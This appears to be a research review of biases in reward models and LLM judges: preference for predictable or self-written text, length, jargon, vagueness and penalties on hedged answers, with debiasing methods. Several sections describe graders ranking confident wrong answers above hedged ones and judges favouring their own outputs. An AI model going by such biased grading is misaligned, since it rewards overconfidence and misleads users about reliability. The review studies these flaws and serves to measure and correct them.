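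These numbers are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the entire answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a tenfold difference in total probability is 0.023 nats per token, which would correspond to about 0.01 points of reward. A tenfold difference at every token would correspond to the full 1.31 points, but a difference that large is nearly four standard deviations among the equally correct HelpSteer pairs.

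A gap of one standard deviation raises the reward by about 0.35 points, which would reverse the ranking only if the correct answer had a small advantage. If the reward depends on the per-token average, the exponent γ for 100-token answers is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The bonus would still matter in training, because long answers differ greatly in total probability. With β at 0.1, an extra 0.35 points multiplies an answer's odds by about 33.

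The formula also assumes that the reward fully reflects the correct answer's advantage. A grader who misses the error in the wrong answer, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers may have done, gives the correct answer little or no credit for avoiding it. Even a small typicality bonus could then determine which answer gets the higher reward.

### Predictability and reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it could favor predictable text without learning to do so from raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a test in which ten reward models scored single-token answers to prompts about the best, the greatest and the worst thing. More common words tended to get higher scores from all ten models on the "best" prompt, from eight on "greatest" and from seven on "worst". The analysis accounted for how positive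 each word was. The paper suggests that some of the base model's information about word frequency carries over into the reward. However, one-word answers are very different from explanations of lift, and a model could penalize rare words without penalizing unusual sentences.

A reward model may also favor text that is typical of a particular AI system. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures this by comparing a text's likelihood under one language model with its likelihood under a panel of others, which removes most of the effect of general predictability. The results point to the styles of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose answers are common in public preference data. A clear, ordinary human explanation could therefore be at a disadvantage simply because it doesn't sound like a popular chatbot.

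Comparisons across languages mostly show the opposite preference. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) measured how surprising the answers in each language were and compared this with the average score reward models gave that language. In 14 of 16 combinations of reward model and task type, languages with more surprising answers tended to score higher, and the average rank correlation was 0.38. The clearest exception was a 27-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks, with a correlation of −0.66.

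The two results do not directly contradict each other. The cross-language comparison used total surprise, which increases with the number of tokens, and some languages need more tokens to say the same thing. A correlation between language averages also doesn't show which of two answers in the same language a reward model would choose. But it does show that reward models don't always score less predictable text lower.

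### LLM judges and familiar text

The early evidence on LLM judges came from comparing them with people. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) took 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that experts had already rated on four qualities, and had GPT-4 rate them too. They used an earlier OpenAI model to calculate each summary's perplexity. The table shows the average perplexity of summaries rated 2 out of 5 and of those given the top rating.

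| Quality | GPT-4, low rating | GPT-4, top rating | Experts, low rating | Experts, top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Factual consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries. The gap in predictability between low-rated and top-rated summaries was over six times as large for GPT-4 as for the experts on coherence, but only about one and a half times as large on factual consistency, the quality closest to correctness. The experts' gap suggests that some of the link between predictability and ratings reflects real quality.

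GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles. Articles whose summaries it rated low for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those whose summaries got the top rating. For the experts' ratings, the averages were nearly the same, at 7.67 and 7.63. Predictable articles might be easier to summarize well, but then the experts should also have rated those summaries higher, so the summaries' quality is a less likely explanation for this finding.

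*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used predictability to explain why LLM judges favor their own answers. The study compared judges' choices with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that language models used as judges favor their own text because it has low perplexity, meaning the model can easily predict it. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested this on six smaller open models. Four of them favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and the preference was about as strong for answers they had not written as for their own. Later Llama models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

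Often, these choices were not between a correct answer and an incorrect one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Both answers were acceptable, so the disagreement is about style and offers little evidence of whether GPT-4 would have preferred a familiar but false answer.

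### Preferences that perplexity does not explain

Newer studies support part of this explanation but not all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Those answers were much more predictable to the judges, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, against −1.38 for answers from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adding predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length reduced the family preference by 61%, leaving 39% of it. Even the 61% may not all be bias, since an answer could be predictable to a judge because it has qualities that deserve a higher score.

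In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found self-preference even among answers of similar perplexity. In their coding test, judges had to say whether a program passed a given unit test, and the researchers could check the verdict by running the program. They compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failing programs with how often they wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference. For nine judges whose internals they could inspect, the researchers also sorted the outputs by perplexity. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48.

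The corresponding ratio on medical conversations was 1.03, but the nine judges' ratios there averaged about 1 even before sorting, so there was little self-preference to explain. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison. Sorting into quarters also matches outputs only roughly, because a judge's own outputs could still be the most predictable within a quarter.

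Recognition explained more than predictability did. Pombal and colleagues asked the judges which programs were their own. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to recognize. A judge may therefore respond to signs of who wrote an answer as well as to how predictable it is.

The language of an answer has a similar effect, separate from predictability. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favored the English answer, although they were instructed to ignore language. English being more predictable to the judges seems to explain only part of this preference. Differences in perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judges' preferences,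 which on its own accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.

When Zhou and colleagues added the answers' languages to a regression on perplexity, the regression explained more of the preferences, especially for Yoruba and other languages with little training data. The addition made less difference for Chinese. To keep differences in phrasing from distorting their measure of perplexity, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style and then counted only the words that carried the content. They did not check all of these rewrites by hand, and they acknowledge that errors in this step could make perplexity look less important than it is.

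### Predictability and quality

If judges learn to prefer predictable text from preference training, that preference should grow as the training proceeds. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have released copies from successive stages of training. Each copy wrote very short stories, then judged pairs of stories written by models from the other family.

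Training made the writing more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than those of the untrained version. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Most of the drop came when the models were trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preference comparisons.

Their taste as judges barely changed. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much a judge's probability of picking a story rose with the story's predictability, controlling for length. They asked the judges which story was better, a question on which all of them had passed a basic competence check. According to the central estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The 95% upper bound on this growth was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for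 the pairs that differed most.

That result limits only how much training added to any preference already in the base model. OLMo-2's base model already favored predictable stories by two or three points on an average pair, and the data don't rule out that training doubled this preference. Zephyr's base model showed no such preference. The study used only ten writing prompts and two families of small models, so it can't rule out a larger effect in current judges. It did not test factual answers.

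Another difficulty was that each pair compared stories from two stages of training, and the stories from trained models were usually more predictable. A judge that seemed to favor predictable stories might have been responding to something else in the trained models' writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried to build pairs by one writer that differed in predictability but not in quality, and they failed in three ways.

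- Asking the model for a story it considered improbable did not make its stories less predictable. They tended towards melodrama, which is itself quite predictable.
- Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, did work, but it damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line says that the river has not existed for centuries.
- Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories gave a smaller difference, and two of the four that the researchers read were incoherent.

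The researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that made the same choices would be choosing sensibly. The sample is tiny, but the HelpSteer estimate has the same problem, because two answers rated equally correct may not be equally coherent. An expert's condensed explanation may be unpredictable but still coherent, and these stories can't show how a judge would treat it.

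### Familiar answers that are wrong

A direct test must offer the grader a familiar wrong answer and a correct one. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) includes 12 such pairs in a hand-made test of several biases. In each pair, the wrong answer repeats common knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom, when the question asks for something else. The test presents each pair in both orders, for 24 trials, and keeps the answers' lengths within a factor of two of each other.

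GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 23 of the 24 trials and GPT-3.5 in 11, slightly worse than guessing. Of the four existing reward models that Park and colleagues tested, two were each right in 22 trials, one in 12, and one in only 8, scoring the familiar wrong answer higher in the other 16.

The more serious error does occur, but a capable judge from 2024 largely avoided it on these questions. The answers were easy to check, because the correct ones followed the instructions more closely than the wrong ones and did not require specialist knowledge. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a grader treats an unfamiliar correct answer that it has trouble verifying.

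Park and colleagues also tried to train the bias away. They retrained one of the two best reward models with added examples in which a plainer correct answer beats a polished one with an error. The model's accuracy on their full set of biases rose from 71.3% to 77.5%, but the number of trials it got right on familiar wrong answers fell from 22 to 14. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were so few trials. Still, training against one kind of appealing error evidently does not necessarily help with another.

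Language models that judge mathematical solutions may reject some because their wording is unfamiliar. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) tested language models as critics that judge whether a solution is right or wrong. For each of three critics, it divided solutions into ten groups by perplexity. The higher a group's perplexity, the more the critic leaned towards judging solutions wrong. We would expect this pattern if critics reject correct solutions for unfamiliar wording, but the trend alone does not show how many correct solutions they rejected.

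## Length, density and technical vocabulary

Reward models mostly do not mark down technical terms or padding, as they would if they simply rewarded whatever was easiest to read. In controlled comparisons, they picked answers with technical terms and answers with padding more often than people did. Developers have since trained some reward models not to favor long answers, and several of those now mark down correct long answers. The direction of the bias seems to depend more on the training data and on earlier corrections than on how hard an answer is to read.

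### Jargon that adds nothing

Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs of answers covering five features: jargon, vagueness, length, list formatting and flattery. The jargon questions were single sentences that users had typed into Chatbot Arena (now Arena). GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer in specialist terms for "a technically proficient audience", then rewrote that version in simple words for non-experts.

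One example is about the benefits of exercise. In the plain version, exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, whereas in the technical version it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation".

The human judges reached a majority on 91 of the 100 jargon pairs and preferred the technical version in 19 of those, or 20.9%. Four openly available reward models scored the technical version higher in 47.5% of pairs on average. That is close to an even split, so the models showed little of the human bias against jargon and no clear preference for it. A model that penalized technical words would have chosen the technical version far less often.

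The study also compared the reward models' choices with the human majority's on each pair. For jargon, they differed on more than 50% of pairs, a share the study calls miscalibration. A model that picked the technical version at random, at the reward models' overall rate of 47.5%, would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices therefore gave essentially no information about which version people would prefer. They could have chosen jargon just as often and disagreed with people on as few as 27% of pairs.

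All of this concerns jargon that the answer did not need, since the questions were simple and GPT-4o could express the same content in everyday words. It is like rewriting the turning answer about the wing as "The airfoil deflects the freestream downward", which non-engineers are right to dislike. But nobody can state the formula in the circulation answer without the concept of circulation. A grader could be indifferent to unnecessary jargon and still mark down an answer that needs its technical terms, or the reverse.

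No one marked the answers right or wrong, so the technical versions might contain errors. Replacing "body weight" with talk of fat metabolism, for example, can easily change a claim slightly. The result concerns the preference between two roughly equivalent answers, and it is evidence against a general penalty on technical vocabulary. It can't show whether a reward model would prefer a plainly worded wrong answer to a technical correct one.

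### Where a taste for jargon could come from

The four reward models all learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it and had a language model label which answers contained jargon. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned only this preference would score answers with jargon about 0.18 points higher. Answers with list formatting were preferred 65.5% of the time over answers without it, which corresponds to 0.64 points.

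Jargon wins slightly more than half the time in the training data but loses four times out of five in the experiment. One plausible reason is that in ordinary data, an answer full of technical terms may also be more detailed or come from a stronger model, while in the experiment the jargon stood alone and was easier to notice. A reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs can't easily separate the effect of the technical terms from that of the knowledge behind them, so it may reward both, which would be an advantage for a correct technical answer.

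For each of the five features, the study correlated the difference between two answers with the choice between them. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Squaring these gives about 1% and 13% of the variation in choices, so the features were much more closely related to the model's choices than to people's. Neither average describes jargon specifically, because each combines all five features. People favored lists about as much as the reward models did but disliked jargon, and these preferences partly cancel in the human average.

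### Vague answers to technical questions

The vagueness test is less reassuring for difficult answers. Its questions were about research on language technology, 78 written by people and 22 generated. Each pair had a vague answer that touched on many aspects of the topic without detail and a specific answer of roughly the same length that went deeper into one aspect. Because the questions required some expertise, three of the researchers voted on these pairs themselves.

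The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the researchers' on more than half of the pairs. One question was about past research on systems that ask clarifying questions. The researchers preferred an answer that named particular models and explained how developers train them on ambiguous dialogues. The reward model gave a higher score to a list of headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", each with a sentence or so of generalities.

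A newcomer can follow an overview like this, and it contains few claims specific enough to be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to falsify. The preference for vague answers looks much more like the suspected bias than the jargon result does. The same reward models often gave lower scores to specialist content, even though specialist wording had little effect on their scores.

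The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, though, because someone who asks how a field has studied a problem may want a broad answer. The three voters had also designed the test and decided in advance that vagueness was a flaw, so they presumably recognized it easily. The study also tested three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), all now well behind the best models, and they too disagreed with people most on vagueness and length.

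### Padding, and correct answers that are too long

People and reward models also disagreed about padding. For the length pairs, GPT-4o was prompted to make an answer longer without changing anything else. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%.

This seems to contradict Wu and Aji, whose crowd workers rated correct 50-word answers well below correct 100-word ones. But a 50-word answer may leave out something useful, whereas padding adds only words. People may therefore value length that adds content and dislike padding, while the reward models rewarded length itself to some degree.

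None of these pairs included a known wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* used pairs that did, built from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A small Llama model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words, with instructions to explain every step thoroughly and keep the answer the same. The table shows how often five reward models preferred each correct version to the incorrect solution.

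| Reward model | Correct solution of ordinary length | Correct solution, expanded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The OpenAssistant model, released in 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length. It did well on the expanded solutions only because the correct one was longer. A test of only expanded solutions would have ranked this model first of the five.

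The other four are newer, and their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for long answers. All four became less accurate when the correct solution was longer. The Ai2 model lost 25 percentage points, so for at least a quarter of the problems, expanding the correct solution made the model score the wrong one higher.

This is direct evidence of the more serious error, in which an answer's form outweighs its correctness. But it is unclear whether expanding a solution makes it more difficult, since it takes longer to read but each step should be easier to follow. The newer models favored the more compact solution, so a dense correct answer would have had the advantage on this test. Part of the drop may also be justified, because a small model expanded the solutions and could have introduced mistakes in the extra steps.

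The newer models penalize long answers only in some settings. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, all four gave longer answers higher scores on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those correlations pool answers to different questions, and the longer answers may have been better. When the reward models scored 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was only about 0.1 in magnitude across the five models. A reward model can thus show a preference for length, no preference or a penalty, depending on the material and on how researchers measure it.

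### Simple cues on unfamiliar comparisons

A bias in the training data matters most when the reward model has few other signals to learn from. Verhoeven and colleagues found that small reward models memorize the easy comparisons. To measure which features of the answers the models relied on, they trained a separate small network to predict from such features how well the models did on trained and unseen pairs, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

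Nine of the features describe complexity. They include word and sentence counts, average sentence length, syllables per word, the number of named entities and the variety of the vocabulary. In PRISM, the dataset in which people score chatbot replies, their combined contribution averaged 0.15 for pairs the models had trained on and 0.36 for pairs they had not. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, the averages were 0.10 and 0.20. On unseen PRISM pairs, only the identity of the chatbot that wrote each answer contributed more.

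The models generally predicted the user's choice better when the preferred answer was the longer and more complex one. In PRISM, many of the pairs they predicted correctly only after training on them had a very brief preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Such a reward model could give a dense expert answer a lower score just because it is short. This would look like a penalty on difficulty, but short, simple answers would also score lower.

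When the preferred answer in an unseen pair had longer words, the models did better in PRISM but worse in Community Alignment, which suggests that they leaned towards long words in the first dataset and away from them in the second. The difference probably comes from the data, because the researchers used the same base model and nearly the same training method on both. PRISM compares answers from 21 chatbots, and the better ones may have used longer words. The answers in Community Alignment all came from one model, so word length could not be a sign of a better chatbot there.

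Syllables are a crude measure of technical vocabulary, and their contribution was small, at 0.06 on unseen PRISM pairs compared with 0.16 for the number of distinct words. The analysis is also only correlational. Together, the features explained 52% of the variation in the models' performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. The reward models were small, with one billion parameters, and predicted users' choices correctly only 63% of the time in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. A version with three billion parameters gave similar results on PRISM.

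The models memorized easy pairs in PRISM partly because the training objective required a larger score gap when the user had expressed a stronger preference. The objective for Community Alignment had no such requirement, but the strength of preference still contributed about twice as much on trained pairs as on unseen ones (0.83 and 0.38). Raters often find it hard to choose between a sound technical answer and a plausible wrong one. If the pattern holds for such questions, the reward model learns least from the comparisons that could teach it to distinguish the two.

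Both datasets record which answers users preferred, not which were correct, so they can show that a reward model relies on complexity but not how often this leads it to choose a wrong answer.

### Training on rewritten answers

One remedy is to train the reward model on examples in which the answer with the misleading feature is the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model further on the new pairs, with the original preferred answer still labeled as preferred. For jargon, they made 750 such pairs and mixed in 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena to keep the model from drifting too far from normal data.

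Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and models chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the changes for each feature, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column.

| Feature added | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
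|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Training clearly improved the models' agreement with people only on vagueness and jargon. The models chose padded answers less often after training, but their agreement with people on length hardly increased. On lists and flattery, the disagreement may have grown. Before training, the models chose lists as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so there was no excess to correct.

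Even on jargon, where the models improved, there is little sign that they learned when people find it appropriate. They learned to choose jargon about as rarely as people do, which could explain most of the improvement. Suppose that training had made the models switch from the technical version to the plain one in a random 25.8% of pairs. Because people preferred the plain version in 79% of pairs, disagreement would have fallen by about 15 points. The actual fall of 17 points is statistically indistinguishable from that.

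This is unsurprising because in every new jargon pair, the technical terms are in the losing answer and contribute nothing to it. A reward model can fit these examples by lowering the score of any technical wording, including wording that a correct answer needs. The 250 ordinary pairs may limit this effect, and accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench was nearly unchanged. But Bharadwaj and colleagues call that benchmark a coarse measure, and they did not test the retrained models on correct answers with necessary technical terms. A better training set would also include pairs in which the technical answer wins because its terms make it more precise.

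### Corrections that move the error

Excessive correction gave the newer reward models trouble with long solutions, and a simple adjustment for length can have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares several ways to correct a reward model without retraining it, using RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers. The better answer is presented more elaborately in the easy pairs, and the worse answer is presented more elaborately in the hard pairs. The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3.

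| Version of the reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for each character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the reward that length predicts | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Editing selected neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The third method estimates how much of the reward depends on length and subtracts it. This raised accuracy by 30 points on hard pairs, where the better answer is the plain one, and lowered it by 29 points on easy pairs, where the better answer is the elaborate one. Accuracy on hard pairs had been no better than chance before the correction, and accuracy on easy pairs was little better than chance after it. Overall accuracy did not change, so that figure alone would not reveal either effect.

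The fixed penalty was a better compromise, with a small gain overall. The last row shows Shinoda and colleagues' proposed method, which replaces the activity of neurons linked to length, bold text and other features with typical values. On this model, it avoided the trade-off mainly because it changed very little. On a smaller reward model, it gained 1.9 points on hard pairs and lost 0.5 on easy ones.

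Adjusting for one cue is difficult because length, formatting and technical wording often occur together, and each can be a sign of a good answer. *One Bias After Another* points out that correcting for a single cue can redirect a complex bias instead of removing it. The paper's own method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, raised the Ai2 model's accuracy on expanded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%.

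*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts several cues at once. The method identifies which patterns inside the reward model correspond to attributes such as length and confidence, then edits the final layer, which converts these patterns into a score. For each new set of answers, it selects the edits for the attributes that most affect those answers' scores. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. Further training on rewritten pairs, a method similar to counterfactual data augmentation, gained only 2.0 points.

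Liu and colleagues limit the strength of each edit so that accuracy on a set of ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount. That should prevent a collapse like the one on the easy pairs above, but only if the ordinary pairs include enough good answers that are long or elaborate. The gain on hard pairs isn't evidence that the limit works, because the length adjustment produced a much larger gain on them while lowering accuracy on the others.

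## Answers that express doubt

An honest answer to a hard question often needs a qualification. Some qualifications limit what the answer covers. For example, the circulation answer about the wing applies to "steady, unseparated two-dimensional flow" and would be too broad without those words. Other qualifications, called hedges, express the writer's own uncertainty, such as "I think" or "I'm not certain". Most tests of graders have used hedges, and many graders give hedged answers lower scores even when the answers are correct.

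Hedges help readers tell knowledge from guesswork. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence, gets 35 right, and phrases every answer as a plain fact. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but a reader who trusts the wording will be wrong 15 times.

People act on hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities along with the opening words of an AI's reply. People chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply began with a hedge. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and just as often when it was a plain statement. If training removes a model's hedges, users will therefore tend to read its guesses as confident answers.

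### How reward models rank hedged answers

*One Bias After Another* proposes an order in which a reward model that knows the subject should rank four versions of an answer, with ties allowed:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

Expressing doubt makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it gives the reader a reason to check the answer, which reduces the harm if it is wrong.

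The researchers tested this on the five reward models from their length experiment, using four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Direct answers read "The answer is X", and hedged answers read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The table shows how often each model preferred the hedged answer to a direct wrong one, averaged over the four sets, before and after the researchers corrected the model. Under the proposed order, every figure should be close to 100%.

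| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer, before | Hedged wrong answer, after | Hedged correct answer, before | Hedged correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 53% | 74% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 52% | 75% |

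Before the correction, all five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. Across the individual question sets, the only exception was the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers are especially plausible. It preferred the hedged answer in 62.6% of those pairs.

Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, which was close to chance even on direct answers, to 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model. The Skywork Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, preferred the hedged correct answer to the direct wrong one in only 26.5% of mathematics pairs.

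This is clearer evidence than the expanded mathematics solutions that wording can outweigh correctness, because the researchers added only a hedge. The main limitation is that every hedge was the same stock phrase attached to a short answer. A specialist's explanation with a specific qualification might fare better.

### Removing the preference for direct answers

The correction works on the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer converts into a score. It doesn't require retraining the model.

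1. Give the reward model several hundred examples in hedged and direct versions, with the same questions and answers in both, and record the hidden state for each.
2. Average the hidden states of the hedged versions, average those of the direct versions, and subtract one average from the other. The questions and answers largely cancel out, so the difference mostly reflects the hedge. Scale it to length one and call it p.
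3. For any new answer with hidden state h, remove the part that lies along p, which gives h′ = h − (p·h)p.
4. Score h′ with the original final layer.

The final layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. A hedge that moves the hidden state a distance d along p therefore changes the score by d(w·p), and step 3 removes that change. The hedge can still affect the score by moving the hidden state in other directions.

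After the correction, hedging the correct answer no longer reduced accuracy on average. The correction evidently carries over to other material. When the original and corrected models disagreed on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the answers the corrected models chose as more uncertain. Mean accuracy on that benchmark was 70.1% both before and after the correction.

The correction also had an unwanted effect on questions where a reward model ranked the answers correctly. On these questions, the direct version of the correct answer should still rank at least as high as the hedged version, but the correction reduced how often models preferred the direct version from 92% to 65%, averaged over models and question sets. On questions where the model ranked the answers wrongly, the figure fell from 81% to 40%.

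The gap between the two kinds of question grew from 11 to 25 points. The researchers conclude that the corrected preference follows the model's own uncertainty. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the corrected model preferred the hedged version when it had ranked the answers wrongly. Both exceptions were in mathematics.

However, the correction might not help a difficult correct answer that the reward model fails to recognize as correct. The model may rank the answer too low with high confidence, and it could then still score the answer higher with a hedge than without one.

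Removing the whole direction can also discard useful information. In a second test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether a model's preferred label matched its accuracy. Full removal raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. Removing only half of the direction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

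### Where the penalty comes from

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of this bias in four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters apparently disliked hedges, did not particularly favor expressions of certainty, and preferred plain statements. The raters may have had good reason, since hedged answers can also be worse.

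The reward model's preference was much stronger. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters should prefer the plain version to the hedged one over 99% of the time. That probably exaggerates the effect, because the test used fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. *One Bias After Another* tested complete answers, and the same model lost the least accuracy of the five models.

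In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. Reward models consistently favored the version with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad.

They proposed two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on both versions of each answer. It learns to favor high confidence on answers that raters preferred and low confidence on answers that raters rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the policy is training:

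r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the answer's reward without the confidence statement, m is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points by stating 90% confidence and loses 0.8 by stating 10%. The signs are reversed for an answer one point below average.

The first remedy reduced a Llama 3 8B model's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, by 6.44 points on grade-school mathematics and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither remedy requires known correct answers, which makes both easier to apply, but both depend on the reward model's other judgments. If the reward model scores a difficult correct answer below average, the formula above will reward the policy for doubting that answer.

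### LLM judges and hedged answers

LLM judges can reject a correct answer because it is hedged, even when they have a reference answer to compare it with. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and an AI's answer to mark right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers, but only 73.7% after the researchers added hedges. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The rate changed little for some larger models, falling 3 points for Llama 3 70B and rising 2 for GPT-4 Turbo.

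This is evidence for the most serious of the three claims about graders, that they reject correct but difficult answers when each is scored on its own. Human judges with the same reference answers were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%), though only three people judged each version of a 100-answer sample.

Some of the rejections may have happened because the hedges were so strong. "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds almost like a refusal, and a strict judge might treat it as one. GPT-4o also did better when it compared a correct answer with a wrong one. Hedging only the correct answer reduced its accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%.

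All of those judges are now old. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven somewhat newer or smaller models scored answers to job interview questions, and all seven gave hedged versions lower average scores. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.74 for confident answers and 2.44 for hedged ones. The paired answers also differed in content, and the hedged one was sometimes better. For example, one hedged answer said that Big-O notation mainly describes an algorithm's worst case. The confident version left out "mainly", which made it less accurate because programmers also use the notation for average cases.

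Instructing a model judge to reward appropriate doubt may not be enough, because models and people differ in how much doubt they attribute to a sentence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared human ratings of how decisive a text sounds with ratings from seven models. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, and GPT-5's was 0.55.

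### When guessing beats "I don't know"

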